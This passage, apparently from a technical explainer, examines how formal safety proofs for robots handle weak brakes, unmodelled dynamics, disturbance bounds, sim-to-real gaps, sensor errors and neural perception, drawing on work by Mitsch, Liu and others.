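### A proof that allows for weak brakes

Better parameter values would have prevented both collisions. Mitsch and colleagues define ε to include sensor and actuator delays as well as computing time. A developer who knows about the slow brakes can therefore use ε = 0.25 s instead of 0.05 s, and the formula then gives 1.06 m. This is more than the 0.81 m above because the formula assumes that the robot accelerates until the brakes take effect.

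For weak brakes, the developer can put in a smaller b. Mitsch and colleagues also proved a theorem for a robot whose actuators vary from moment to moment. Between the control program and the differential equations, they insert the step

δ := *; ?(0 < Δ ≤ δ ≤ 1); ã := δa

The program commands the acceleration a, but the robot gets ã, which is a multiplied by some factor δ between Δ and 1. The factor can change every cycle, and the model does not determine how. If Δ is 0.5, the robot gets at least half of the acceleration or braking that the program commands.

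The worst case is a robot that accelerates at full strength on good ground and reaches a slippery patch just as it has to brake. To find the distance it needs, one can repeat the derivation above. Nothing changes in the first cycle, and the braking rate afterwards is bΔ instead of b:

v²/(2bΔ) + (A/(bΔ) + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

For stationary obstacles, this is exactly the condition that Mitsch and colleagues printed and proved. The table applies it to the example robot.

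| Weakest braking, as a share of b | Distance needed at 1 m/s | Highest safe speed at 0.6025 m |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.60 m | 1.00 m/s |
| 80% | 0.74 m | 0.89 m/s |
| 50% | 1.15 m | 0.70 m/s |
| 25% | 2.26 m | 0.49 m/s |

The robot needs this extra clearance on dry floors too, unless it can tell that the floor ahead is dry. Moving obstacles increase the extra clearance, because they have more time to approach a robot that takes longer to stop. If obstacles can move at 1 m/s, the example robot needs 1.70 m with good brakes and 3.30 m with brakes at half strength. When obstacles can move, the theorem guarantees only that the robot does not hit anything while the robot itself is moving.

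The proof itself was cheap. With the factor it has 56,297 steps, compared with 51,956 for the same robot with perfect actuators.

The theorem does not cover brakes that fail completely, because Δ has to be greater than zero. The factor δ is never greater than 1, so it cannot represent a robot that accelerates harder than the program commands, as gravity makes it do on the 5% ramp. For the ramp, a developer has to raise A to 1.49 m/s² and lower b to 0.51 m/s², which gives a distance of about 1.18 m. In every case, someone has to measure to find the right number.

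### Errors that no constant covers

If the robot speeds up for a while and then slows steadily to a stop, as the equations describe, but the constants are wrong, the equations have a parameter error. A larger ε or a smaller b helps with this kind of error. A structural error arises when the motion depends on something the equations have no variable for. No choice of constants then makes the equations right, and a change that looks safe in the model can be dangerous on the real robot.

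The robot may tip over, for example. Suppose a tall delivery robot has its centre of mass 1 m above the floor and 10 cm behind its front wheels. If it brakes harder than about 0.98 m/s², its rear wheels lift off the floor. In the equations, stronger brakes always shorten the stopping distance, but they may make the real robot fall forward. The model treats the robot as a point and has no variable for tilt. That point would still be at a safe distance from the obstacle even if the top of the real robot had fallen across it.

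A changed payload can cause either kind of error. If a load doubles the robot's mass and the braking force stays the same, the braking deceleration b halves. The developer can allow for this by setting b to its value for the heaviest permitted load. But a load on a high shelf also raises the centre of mass, and liquid in a half-full tank keeps moving after the robot has begun to brake.

Slip is a similar problem, which the factor Δ covers if the robot slides in a straight line. Mitsch and colleagues give slippery ground as their example of reduced braking. If the wheels slide sideways, the relation between speed, radius and turning rate also stops holding, which invalidates the rule for sharp turns but not the argument with the square.

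A robot arm with flexible joints can keep swinging after its motor stops. If the tip moves at 1 m/s and the arm vibrates at 5 Hz, the tip overshoots by about 3 cm. A developer could add 3 cm to the safety distance, much as Bohrer and colleagues allowed for the 2.5 cm that their GoPiGo3 needs to stop. Adding a margin is reasonable for any effect with a known limit, but the 3 cm comes from a calculation that treats the joint as a spring. The proof does not model that spring, so the arm's safety depends partly on a calculation that the prover has not checked. A modest margin is not enough for tipping, because a robot that has started to fall does not stop after a few centimetres.

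Both kinds of error can occur in the same joint. *EquiMus* (2025) compares a simulation with a real robot whose joints are driven by air pressure. According to the paper, the two may differ because static friction holds a joint still and then releases it abruptly, and because slow valves delay the motion. A longer ε could account for the delay, but a joint that sticks and then jumps needs different equations.

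Changing the equations means doing the proof again. Kabra, Mitsch and Platzer did this for trains in *Verified Train Controllers for the Federal Railroad Administration Train Kinematics Model*, using a motion model that combines braking with forces from slopes and curves. A model with one fixed braking rate would have to assume the steepest descent everywhere on the line. Some forces can safely be left out. Air resistance, for instance, normally helps a train stop, so omitting it makes the calculated stopping distance longer than the real one.

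### Legs and hands

Driving is about the easiest kind of robot motion to model, because the wheels stay on the floor and the same equations apply the whole time. A walking robot puts its feet down and lifts them several times a second, and each combination of feet on the ground has its own equations. A four-legged robot has 16 combinations, or 81 if a foot on the ground can either grip or slide. When a foot lands, the speeds of the joints change almost instantly.

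The number of variables grows as well. A four-legged robot with three motors per leg has 12 joint angles, and its body has three coordinates for position and three for orientation. With a speed for each, the model has 36 variables before it includes any obstacle. In the aircraft proofs, arithmetic with 18 variables had to be simplified by hand. dL can express a walking robot, since it allows choices between different differential equations, but a proof would have to cover all the combinations.

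A walking robot also lacks the safe action that the driving proofs rely on, which is braking. Mitsch and colleagues' robot may brake at any moment, and once it has stopped it stays where it is. A two-legged robot that freezes in mid-step falls over. Its invariant would have to ensure that it can always place a foot somewhere that keeps it upright, which is much harder to state than a stopping distance.

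Robot hands have a similar problem with contact. A position error of 1 mm makes a wheeled robot stop 1 mm too late, but when a robot hand presses on a hard surface that resists with 100 newtons per millimetre, the same error changes the force by 100 newtons, roughly the weight of a 10 kg object. An object's weight and slipperiness may also be unknown until the hand tries to lift it. The surgical robot proof avoids these questions. Its equations include the force of the surgeon's hand but not the force with which bone pushes back on the tool.

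*Whole-Body Inverse Dynamics MPC for Legged Loco-Manipulation* (2025) describes experiments on a four-legged robot with an arm, whose controller repeatedly uses a model of the robot to plan its next movements. In one lower-leg joint, the torque and speed on the real robot differed noticeably from the simulation, especially when the foot touched down or lifted off. At such moments, the controller's model can be wrong about whether the foot is on the ground. The model also left out motor friction and the inertia of the spinning rotors, which made the real torques less accurate. Computing a plan took 12.5 milliseconds on average in simulation but occasionally up to 20 on the robot, so a control cycle bound based on the simulated average would have been too low.

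### How large the errors are on real joints

Recent measurements on legged robots suggest that a manufacturer's figures do not predict well how a motor moves. *Around the World* (2026) describes a 270-gram four-legged robot driven by small servo motors. Its developers mounted one leg on a stand with the foot in the air, sent commands to each joint, and compared the movement with a simulation. With the motor's nominal settings, the simulated joint angle was off by about 0.49 radians, or 28 degrees. After they fitted values for stiffness, damping, friction and inertia, the error fell to 0.029 radians at the hip and 0.025 at the knee, both less than 2 degrees. The fitted values also worked for a second motor of the same type that they had not used in the fitting.

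Part of the original error arose because the nominal model had no terms for friction or for the inertia of the motor's moving parts, and adjusting the stiffness alone would not have added them. The foot never touched the ground, so the experiment shows how well the model fits a free leg but not how well it fits a leg that carries the robot.

Fitted values for each joint may not be enough for a leg with a more complicated mechanism. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap in Parallel-Link Leg Mechanisms via Simulator-Side Dynamics Normalization* (2026) describes a leg whose motors act through connected rods, so the inertia of one motor affects more than one joint. The leg's developers measured the inertia and damping of the motors and a command delay of 3 milliseconds. They then had to add forces to the simulation for the coupling between the joints and the inertia of the rods, because the simulator's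 motor settings treat each joint separately.

The accuracy of a motor model also depends on how the motor was measured. In *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation*, Kovalev, Chaikovskaia and colleagues (2026) compared two models of the same kind of motor. They fitted one to measurements from a test stand, where the motor mostly ran at steady speed, and the other to recordings of the motor's angle and speed as it followed changing commands. On new movements, the first model was wrong by 14.20 thousandths of a radian on average and the second by as little as 7.54. Inertia can't be measured from a motor running at constant speed, but it affects the motion whenever a robot starts, stops or hits something. A brake test would have the same flaw if it recorded only the steady part of the braking and missed the moment when the brakes engage.

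Even errors this small can add up over many steps when they occur in twelve joints. Kovalev and colleagues trained one walking program in a simulation with a refined motor model and another with the simulator's default model. Over ten runs, the real robot walked 46% farther on average and turned off course 75% less with the first program than with the second.

These figures show that errors can come from terms missing from a model as well as from wrong constants. They are not braking rates, though, so they cannot be used in the stopping-distance formula. For a wheeled robot, a developer would have to measure braking with the heaviest load and on the worst floor the robot will drive on, including the time before the brakes take hold.

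## How can the error of the model be measured and put into the proof?

The factor δ for weak brakes is one case of a general method. Developers can keep their simplified equations, add an unknown error to them, and prove that the robot is safe for every error up to a certain size. If the equations are x' = f(x, u), where x is the robot's state and u is the command, the new model is

x' = f(x, u) + w, with w in W

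The error w is called a disturbance, and it can change at any moment as long as it stays in the bounded set W. A proof for this model covers friction, slopes and flexible joints without a variable for any of them, provided their combined effect keeps w inside W. The proof cannot show that this condition holds, so someone has to find a suitable W and justify it.

### A disturbance in the corridor

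Suppose the corridor robot's speed can be off by up to 2 cm/s. The distance to the obstacle then changes at the rate d' = −v + w, with w between −2 and 2. In a 0.22-second cycle the robot can cover 27 × 0.22 = 5.94 cm instead of 5.5 cm, so raising the threshold to 5.94 cm seems to be enough.

But the theorem is now false, because the model still allows d to shrink at 2 cm/s when the robot has stopped and v is 0. Over many cycles, the stopped robot in the model can creep through the obstacle. If the real robot stays put when its motors are off, a better bound is |w| ≤ 0.08v, which is 2 cm/s at top speed and zero at rest. With this bound, the threshold of 5.94 cm works, and the invariant becomes d ≥ 1.08v(ε − t). The right-hand side falls at the rate 1.08v, and d never falls faster than that.

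A constant bound on the disturbance that is large enough for the worst case can make it impossible to prove that a safe robot is safe. The bound therefore often has to depend on the state and the command.

### Enlarging the model until it contains the recordings

The most direct way to find W is to record the real robot and enlarge W until the model can reproduce every recording. Liu (2024), in *Modeling and Identification for Formally Safe Human-Robot Interaction*, applied this method to robot arms and to people walking near robots.

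To test a recording, one gives the model the recording's starting state and commands. Because the disturbance can vary, the model predicts a set of possible positions for each moment, called the reachable set. The recording passes if every measurement lies in the reachable set for its time. A model is reachset conformant if every recording the real robot could produce would pass this test. If the reachable sets of such a model never touch an obstacle, the real robot never touches it either.

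If a cart accelerates at the commanded rate plus a disturbance of at most α, its position after t seconds can differ from the undisturbed prediction by up to αt²/2. If a recording shows a difference of 4 mm after 0.2 seconds, α has to be at least 0.2 m/s². A difference of 1 cm after 0.5 seconds requires only 0.08 m/s², which 0.2 m/s² already covers. The smallest α that fits all the measurements is the largest value that any one of them requires.

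Liu's method does the same for several variables at once. For linear equations, it subtracts the undisturbed prediction from each recording and finds the smallest disturbance sets that explain all the remaining differences. Finding these sets is a linear program, a kind of optimization problem that computers solve quickly even with very many measurements.

Liu sent fixed sequences of torques to the motors of a six-jointed Schunk arm, without correcting the motion along the way. The arm repeated each sequence 15 times from the same position, for a total of 152 sets of runs. Identical torques produced visibly different movements. One of the main reasons was the temperature of the joints, which the model had no variable for, so the disturbance had to include its effect. The unexplained torque at the second joint covered a range of about 9.5 newton metres when the model had to contain both the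 measured positions and the measured speeds, but only 1.9 newton metres when it had to contain just the positions. A proof that concerns only the arm's position can use the smaller range.

A disturbance can also stand in for a missing term, but a model that includes the term needs a smaller disturbance. *Reachability-based Identification, Analysis, and Control Synthesis of Robot Systems* (Liu, Schürmann and Althoff, 2021) compared several models of the same arm. The simplest assumed that each joint accelerates as commanded, apart from the disturbance. Another also included a delay of 4 milliseconds before a command reaches the arm and 4 more before a measurement comes back. For the first joint, the reachable sets of the simplest model were about 13 times as large as those of the model with the delays.

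### Why the recordings are not enough

Liu and colleagues next had a computer search for the controller gains with the smallest guaranteed error. The gains determine how strongly the motors react to an error. With the models that left out the delay, the computer chose very high gains, because a strong reaction does no harm in those models. The real arm became unstable with these gains. Accounting for recordings of the unstable arm then required disturbances so large that the computer found no gains that met the constraints.

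Before this happened, the models had contained every measurement in the recordings. But those recordings came from an arm with moderate gains, and the new gains produced behaviour that the old ones had not. A set W measured under one controller may therefore be too small for another. Liu and colleagues measure again after each change of controller, until no new recording falls outside the model. They also warn that deliberately testing unstable behaviour could endanger the robot and its operator.

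Even with a fixed controller, the number of tests can make the evidence look stronger than it is. A later experiment in Liu's thesis used 497,880 test cases for each joint, taken from 33 minutes and 20 seconds of motion. Each test case lasted half a second and a new one started every 4 milliseconds, so neighbouring test cases share almost all their measurements. The recording contains only 4,000 half-second stretches that do not overlap.

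Liu does not claim that passing such tests proves conformance, because some cases will always remain untested and the arm itself can change. The thesis proposes that the robot keep checking its measurements against the model and stop safely when one falls outside what the model allows.

### Bounding the difference from a simulator

If the model's error changes smoothly from one state to the next, a measurement in one state also limits the error in nearby states. *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2024) uses this idea to bound the error everywhere. The measurements compare simple equations with a high-fidelity simulator (a program that models the robot in much more detail), not with a real robot.

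Let f(x, u) be the next state according to the equations and f̂(x, u) the next state in the simulator. A simulation-gap function γ (gamma) satisfies

|f̂(x, u) − f(x, u)| ≤ γ(x, u)

for every state x in a bounded range and every command u, with a separate bound for each variable. A controller that is safe for every disturbance between −γ and γ is then safe in the simulator. The function is computed in four steps:

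1. Cover the range of states with balls of radius r, and use the centre of each ball as a sample.
2. For each sample and each of a finite list of commands, compute one step with the equations and one with the simulator, and record the difference.
3. Choose a simple form for γ, such as a polynomial, and find coefficients that keep it as low as possible without going below any recorded difference.
4. Raise the result by L·r, where L says how quickly things can change between samples.

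The last step relies on Lipschitz constants, which limit how steep a function can be. If the true difference changes by at most L₁ per unit of distance, it can be at most L₁r larger anywhere in a ball of radius r than at the centre. The fitted function, whose constant is L₂, can be at most L₂r lower there. Raising the fitted function by (L₁ + L₂)r therefore makes it an upper bound on the true difference at all the states between the samples too.

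Sangeerth and colleagues describe this as a guarantee with "100% correctness", but they estimate the Lipschitz constants from a finite number of samples. If the simulator behaves abruptly in a small region between samples, the recorded differences and the estimated constants can both miss it. The argument is sound if the constants are true upper limits, which someone would have to show from the simulator's equations or assume. A walking robot may have no useful constant, because a tiny change in the height of a foot can determine whether the foot hits the ground during the next step.

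The number of samples also grows quickly as r shrinks. Halving r takes about four times as many samples for a pendulum, which has two variables, and would take about 69 billion times as many for a four-legged robot, which has 36.

#### The two case studies

In the first case study, the angle of a pendulum in the simulator PyBullet had to stay within a given range. A controller designed only for the simple equations let the angle leave the range. A controller that also accounted for the simulation gap kept it inside, though from a smaller set of starting states. In the second study, a small wheeled robot called a Turtlebot had to reach a target in the simulator Gazebo. The robot hit an obstacle when its controller was designed only for the simple equations, but reached the target when the design accounted for the gap.

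The printed bounds do not fit these results. The pendulum's speed is limited to 0.5 radians per second, so it turns at most 0.0025 radians in a 5-millisecond step. The printed γ allows an error of about 0.0076 radians in every step. An error that always pointed the same way would push the pendulum out of the range whatever the motor did, so no controller could be proved safe against this bound. The Turtlebot has the same problem, since it moves at most 0.01 units per step and its bound is about 0.063.

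Most of the pendulum's bound comes from the fourth step. The fitted function is at most 0.0012 at the samples, and the allowance for the space between them adds about 0.0068. That allowance corresponds to a radius of 0.0056, but the text gives 0.0022. Even with the smaller radius, the bound would be above 0.0025. The simulations suggest that designing for a disturbance helped, but the guarantee for these controllers either depends on different numbers or does not hold.

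Later work by Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, replaces the polynomial bound with a neural network and again claims a guarantee for states outside the training data. Its examples are a pendulum and a robot with Mecanum wheels, which let it drive sideways. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) allows for randomness in the simulator and offers a guarantee that holds with a stated probability. In both papers, the data or the guarantee concerns a high-fidelity simulator, so applying the result to a real robot requires separate evidence that the simulator is accurate.

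### Bounds that hold with some probability

Statistical methods allow a bound to fail sometimes and estimate how often it does. Hsieh (2023), in *Abstractions for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems*, proves that a system is safe if its surroundings behave as a simplified model allows, then uses sampling to estimate how often they behave differently.

The simplest statistical bound on the model's error is the largest error in n runs of the robot. If these runs and the next one are independent and come from the same distribution, each of the n + 1 runs is equally likely to have the largest error. The next run therefore exceeds the bound with a probability of at most 1/(n + 1), which is 1% after 99 runs.

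This argument needs no smoothness constant, but it assumes that the conditions stay the same. Liu's arm behaved differently as its joints warmed up, and new gains made it unstable. A hundred runs with a cold arm or the old gains would have given a bound for the wrong distribution.

Showing that a failure probability is very small also takes very many runs. Liu cites an argument by Cheng, Murray and Burdick that robots near people need a failure probability below 10⁻⁸. With the simple bound, showing this would take about 100 million runs. At 5 seconds each, one robot would have to run nonstop for almost 16 years, and it would wear out in that time.

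Learned error models can need less data because they make stronger assumptions. For example, a Gaussian process fits a curve to the measured errors and puts a band around it that is wider where there are fewer measurements. Sangeerth and colleagues note that the guarantees for controllers based on this method assume a limit on how complicated the true error function is. A finite set of measurements cannot confirm that limit, just as it cannot confirm a Lipschitz constant.

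#### One cycle and one minute

It also matters whether a probability applies to a whole run or to a single control cycle. If errors follow a normal distribution, a band of two standard deviations on either side of the mean contains about 95.4% of them. A robot that makes 20 decisions a second goes through 1,200 cycles in a minute. If the cycles are independent, the probability that the error stays in the band for the whole minute is

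0.954¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 3 × 10⁻²⁵

On average, the error leaves the band in about 55 of the 1,200 cycles. A safety proof that assumes the error stays in the band therefore almost never applies to a full minute of driving.

The robot may not crash even when the error leaves the band. The error may be only slightly too large, it may push the robot away from the obstacle, or there may be no obstacle nearby. If the invariant still holds at the next decision, the proof applies again from that point until the error next leaves the band. The probability of a collision therefore can't be read from the 95.4%.

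The band holds throughout a minute of 1,200 cycles with a probability of at least 99% if the probability that the error leaves the band in any given cycle is at most 0.01/1,200, or 1 in 120,000. The cycles do not have to be independent, because the probability that at least one fails is never greater than the sum of the individual probabilities. If the error is normally distributed, the band has to extend about 4.5 standard deviations instead of 2. A few thousand measurements can hardly show whether the distribution is still normal that far out.

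Errors on a real robot are rarely independent. On a wet patch of floor, the brakes are weak for many cycles in a row. Minutes without any failure are then more common than calculated, but the failures that do occur come together and push in the same direction. A developer can avoid this problem by treating each one-minute run as a single measurement and recording its largest error, but this leaves far fewer measurements.

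### When the bound is too large for the task

A larger W is easier to justify, but it leaves the robot less freedom to act. In Liu's later experiment with the Schunk arm, the motor limits allowed accelerations up to 26 rad/s² at the first joint. The planned motions used at most 2, and the guarantee required reserving about 21 more for correcting disturbances, although the arm would seldom need that much. If the disturbances had been an eighth larger, the same gains could have required more than the motor can deliver. The computer would have had to choose weaker gains, and the arm would have followed its path less accurately.

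The trade-off is clearer for a robot among people. Nobody knows what commands a pedestrian follows, so Liu's model treats a pedestrian's whole acceleration as a disturbance and assumes that people accelerate at no more than 0.6 m/s² and walk no faster than 2 m/s. In a simulation where a robot had to cover about 23 metres among 60 pedestrians, Liu compared this model with a more cautious one, also used by Mitsch and colleagues, in which a person can move at full speed in any direction at any moment.

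| Direction of the crowd | Time with the acceleration limit | Time with the more cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the robot | 26 s | 108 s |
| Across its path | 38 s | 114 s |
| Towards the robot | 159 s | 520 s |

With either model, the robot never hit anyone while it was moving, but the cautious model slowed it to an average of 5 cm/s against the crowd.

Liu checked the faster model on a video of 420 pedestrians on a street in Zurich. Of 20,084 short stretches of walking, 19,843 (98.8%) stayed within the predicted sets, but conformance requires all of them to do so. Only 12 of the 241 failures were due to the acceleration limit, the assumption that made the robot up to four times as fast. In those 12, someone changed direction too abruptly. In the other 229, someone moved faster than 2 m/s, which would also have broken the more cautious model if it had the same top speed.

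Liu suggests using the model in places where people can be required to walk, such as factories. On an open street, W would have to include people who run, and the robot would have to keep a greater distance from everyone, including those who are walking.

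## What does the proof assume about the robot's sensing?

A robot can be unsafe even when the model of its motion is perfect, if its control program uses the wrong distances. Most dL proofs rule this out by using one variable for both the reading and the real quantity, as the corridor proof does with d. In the basic models of Mitsch and colleagues, the control program reads the robot's true position and speed and the obstacle's true position.

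### A measured value beside the true one

The standard remedy is to give the reading its own variable. In the corridor, let d̂ be the distance that the sensor reports and Δ its largest error. Before each decision the model takes the step

d̂ := *; ?|d̂ − d| ≤ Δ

so the reading can be any number within Δ of the truth. The control program may use only d̂, while the differential equation still changes d. If the program drives only when d̂ ≥ εV + Δ, the true distance is at least d̂ − Δ and therefore at least εV, and the rest of the old proof works unchanged.

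The GoPiGo3's sensor error of 3 cm raises the threshold from 5.5 to 8.5 cm, and the 2.5 cm that the robot needs to stop raises it to 11 cm. The sensor can also underestimate distances. Leaving the stopping distance aside, a reading just under 8.5 cm can come from an obstacle almost 11.5 cm away, so the robot sometimes stops almost 6 cm earlier than it would with a perfect sensor.

Mitsch and colleagues proved the same kind of result for a robot that moves in two dimensions. The measured position p̂ can be up to Δ from the true position p, and the required distance to the obstacle grows by exactly Δ. The robot in the stopping-distance calculation needs 0.60 m at 1 m/s with a perfect sensor, and 0.70 m if its measured position can be off by 10 cm. The proof has 57,775 steps, about 11% more than the proof for a perfect sensor.

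This theorem makes no assumption about how the errors are distributed. The robot is safe even if they all point towards the obstacle for an hour, as long as none exceeds Δ. But the theorem covers only errors in the robot's own position, such as those of a GPS receiver, and assumes the obstacle's position is known exactly. Mitsch and colleagues leave errors in measured distances to future work and expect them to be easier to handle. In the meantime, a developer can enlarge each obstacle by the largest error in its position.

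### Errors in speed

Mitsch and colleagues use a measured speed v̂ that differs from the true speed by at most Δᵥ. The control program then calculates the stopping distance for v̂ + Δᵥ, the highest speed consistent with the reading. An error of 0.1 m/s adds 11.5 cm to the required distance when the reading is 1 m/s, and 21.5 cm when it is 2 m/s. A speed error adds more distance as the robot goes faster because the stopping distance depends on the square of the speed, whereas a position error adds the same amount at every speed.

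This model still assumes that the program can read the robot's true speed when checking whether it has stopped. Only then may the robot choose zero acceleration and stay where it is. Mitsch and colleagues argue that a robot should be able to tell when it has stopped. That is usually reasonable, but a wheel sensor might report zero for any speed below 5 cm/s. If the program then releases the brakes, the robot could roll 3 metres in a minute, and the theorem does not cover this.

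Mitsch and colleagues treat position error and speed error in separate theorems. A robot with both errors needs a model that includes both.

Speed errors matter even more for the aircraft, because the safe regions are based on a prediction of the whole encounter from one set of measurements, which the proof assumes are exact. Jeannin and colleagues left the size of the zone that the intruder must not enter as a variable in their theorem, so position errors could be handled by enlarging the zone, say from 500 by 100 feet to 700 by 150. This would require repeating the comparison with the table, but not the proof. No single enlargement covers climb-rate errors in every encounter, because the resulting height error grows with time. In the example where the aircraft pass after about 22 seconds, an error of 5 feet per second in the relative climb rate produces a height error of 110 feet, which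 is more than the original vertical limit of 100 feet.

Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, state the general rule that a decision must be safe for every true value compatible with the measurement. In their example, a pilot measures another aircraft's speed and may fly straight on only if this is safe for every speed within Δ of the reading. Their guarantee assumes "non-faulty sensors", whose readings are always within Δ of the true value. For faults and outliers, they rely on sensor fusion software that the proof does not check. This software combines readings from several sensors and corrects those that do not fit.

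### Missing readings and blind spots

A sensor can also stop delivering readings for a while. Mitsch and colleagues list an extra distance of gΔ_d for "intermittent sensor failure" in their summary of safety conditions, but they define neither symbol and give no model or theorem for this case. g may be the number of missed readings and Δ_d the error that each of them adds. If a robot loses its position signal and estimates its position from its wheels, with up to 1 cm of new error per cycle, it needs 10 cm more clearance after ten cycles. The program can add this clearance only if it can tell that a reading is missing.

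A theorem does cover the limited field of view. The robot's sensor covers an angle γ (gamma) centered on its direction of travel, and the robot checks its distance only from obstacles it can see. It must also be able to stop before its path leaves the area it could see when it chose the path, since an obstacle may be just outside.

On a curve of radius r, the robot leaves this area after turning through the angle γ. This is because the sensor covers γ/2 on each side, and a straight line from the start of an arc to a later point on it deviates from the initial direction by half the angle turned. By then the robot has travelled γr, with γ in radians, so γr has to exceed the stopping distance. With a 90° field of view, the example robot at 1 m/s may not take a curve with a radius below about 38 cm. With 60°, the limit is about 58 cm.

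The condition contains an angle but no range. On a nearly straight path r is very large, so the condition holds at any speed, as if the sensor could detect obstacles at any distance. If fog or a weak laser limits the range to 2 m, the example robot has to stay below about 1.9 m/s to stop within that distance, and a developer has to add this limit to the model.

### Why a neural detector does not fit

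Many robots find people and objects with a neural network that takes a camera image and lists the position and class, such as "person" or "chair", of each item in it. Δ covers small errors in position, but it does not cover cases where the network misses a person, reports an object that does not exist or assigns the wrong class.

If a person stands 1 m in front of the corridor robot and the detector misses them, the program receives the distance to the next object behind them, perhaps a wall 10 m away. To cover this error, Δ would have to be 9 m, and the robot could not move in any corridor where it had less than about 9 m of free space. In a longer corridor the error could be larger still, so no finite margin is enough to cover every undetected person.

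The proofs about ground robots exclude missed obstacles. In the model, the robot always tests its distance from the arbitrary point that represents the obstacle before it accelerates or picks a new curve. If a real robot accelerates because its detector missed someone, its behaviour is not a run of the model, so the proofs don't cover it.

The proof for a limited field of view has a variable that records whether an obstacle is visible. The model gives this variable an arbitrary value, unconnected to the obstacle's position, so someone standing directly in front of the robot can count as invisible. The theorem is still true in that case, but it does not rule out a collision. Its postcondition, which Mitsch and colleagues call passive orientation safety, covers only obstacles the robot detected.

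#### Wrong classes and invented objects

Misclassifying an obstacle can be dangerous even when its measured position is exact. One of Mitsch and colleagues' models gives each obstacle its own maximum speed, so that the robot can pass closer to a wall than to a pedestrian.

If the detector classifies a person as a pillar, the example robot, moving at 1 m/s, may still accelerate when the person is 0.61 m away, although it needs 1.70 m from someone who may walk at 1 m/s. If the person walks towards the robot, they collide about 0.3 seconds later, with the robot still moving at about 0.78 m/s. The developer can avoid this by treating every obstacle as a pedestrian, but the robot must then keep 1.70 m away from walls too.

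False detections do less harm in these proofs, because the robot is always allowed to brake. The corridor proof uses only half of the sensor assumption, that the reading is never more than Δ too long. If the detector reports an obstacle that isn't there, the robot stops unnecessarily and may never reach its goal, but it doesn't hit anything. This holds only if braking is safe. The tall delivery robot that tips over under hard braking could fall because of a false detection, and an aircraft that climbs in response to one may move closer to other traffic.

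#### Errors that persist

A single missed detection would rarely matter if the next image corrected it. Suppose the example robot drives at 1 m/s towards someone standing still, who comes into view 5 m away. It has to begin braking when it is about 0.6 m from the person, so it makes 88 decisions before that point. If the detector missed people in 10% of images, independently each time, the probability of missing this person 88 times in a row would be 10⁻⁸⁸.

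But misses tend to persist. The robot moves only 5 cm between images, so whatever caused the network to miss a person in one image is probably still there in the next. In the extreme case, a detector might always find nine people out of ten and never find the tenth, perhaps because that person is sitting on the floor. It would also miss people in 10% of images, but the robot would drive into one stationary person in ten. Its miss rate on separate images would be the same as that of a detector whose misses are independent, so a developer has to count whole encounters to find out how often the robot would fail to stop.

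The errors have no useful bound, so any argument for safety has to rely on how often they occur and how long they last.

Misses can also cluster in particular conditions. A detector might miss 0.5% of people in ordinary light but 20% when a low sun shines into the camera. If that happens for 5% of the time the robot works, and the robot meets people at a steady rate, the overall miss rate is about 1.5%, and about two thirds of all misses occur in that 5% of the time. Testing only at midday would give a miss rate of 0.5%. Rain, a dirty lens or a camera mounted at a different height can have a similar effect. The developer therefore needs a separate miss rate for each condition in which the robot will work, and a way to keep it from working in other conditions.

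Sensor fusion can help if the sensors fail for different reasons. A laser scanner, such as the one in the SAMS project, measures the distance to whatever reflects its beam without having to recognise it, so the robot can stop for a person the camera software missed. But a scanner that sweeps a single horizontal plane at shin height can miss a tabletop above that plane or a hand on the floor below it, and glass may let the beam through. Combining the two sensors does not help if the camera also fails to detect the glass.

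### Facts that no distance sensor reports

Some control programs rely on facts that are not measurements at all. A robot may drive fast only while no people are in its zone, or lift its arm only after it has grasped an object. In dL, such a fact can be a variable that is 1 if the fact is true and 0 if it is false:

?empty = 1; v := *; ?0 ≤ v ≤ V_fast

As with d in the corridor, using one variable assumes that the reported value is always correct. A separate variable for the reported value helps less than it did there, because a yes-or-no value can't be off by a small amount that a margin would cover. The proof can still allow false reports of "occupied", which only make the robot drive slowly, but it has to assume that the zone is empty whenever the program receives "empty".

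Even this one-sided assumption can be hard to satisfy. A light curtain detects when someone crosses the edge of a zone and interrupts its beams, but it can't detect whether someone is already inside. If a program starts with empty = 1 and changes it only when the beams are interrupted, that value will be wrong if a technician was in the zone when the robot was switched on. The proof therefore depends on someone checking the zone before the robot starts.

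Grasping raises a similar problem. Sensors in the gripper can measure how far apart the fingers are and how hard they press. If the fingers stop 4 cm apart, the robot is probably holding something, but it may be the wrong object, or the right one held so close to its edge that it will slip. If the object's weight determines how quickly the robot can brake, mistaking a full container for an empty one also makes the constant b wrong in the model of the robot's motion.

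Developers can also ask such questions of a vision-language model, a neural network that takes images and text and answers in text. It can answer questions for which no dedicated sensor exists, such as whether a cup is full or whether the person by the door is about to come in. But the control program has to turn the answer into a value it can test, and an answer such as "the path is clear" has no Δ. The answer may also change with the wording of the question, and none of these proofs has a variable for that wording.

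A developer can make the proof depend less on such answers by letting them only slow the robot down, while distance measurements alone decide whether it may speed up. A wrong "the path is clear" then does no harm, provided the distance sensor detects the person. This doesn't work for every task, since no distance measurement shows whether a cup is full. Where the proof has to rely on a neural network, it needs a different kind of assumption about the network's output, such as a perception contract, which limits the values the network can return in a given situation.

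## Can a neural perception module be proved accurate enough?

Proving a program correct requires a formula for what it should do. Nobody can write that formula for a neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images. It would have to define in terms of pixel values which images contain a pedestrian, and pedestrians vary widely in size, colour and lighting. There are also too many possible images to list the right answer for each one. Hsieh calculates that the number of possible colour images with 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for vision networks, has more than 362,000 digits.

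Treating the camera and the network as a single component makes the task easier to define. The component's input is the real situation, and its output is a number such as the car's distance from the centre of its lane. If the car is 40 cm left of the centre, the output should be close to 40 cm. This definition doesn't specify how close the output has to be, or how anyone can know that it is close enough.

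### What network verifiers prove

Tools for verifying neural networks do work with pixels. They start from one image p and try to prove that the network's answer stays the same for every image p′ with

|p′ᵢ − pᵢ| ≤ δ for every pixel i

Researchers call this property local robustness. With brightness values from 0 to 255 and δ = 2, a proof covers an enormous number of images, but they all look like p to a person.

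A robust network can still be wrong. For example, a network that reports "no pedestrian" for every image is perfectly robust. A person can check the network's answer for an image p, but the proof then covers only images within distance δ of p, and the camera on a moving robot will hardly ever produce such an image.

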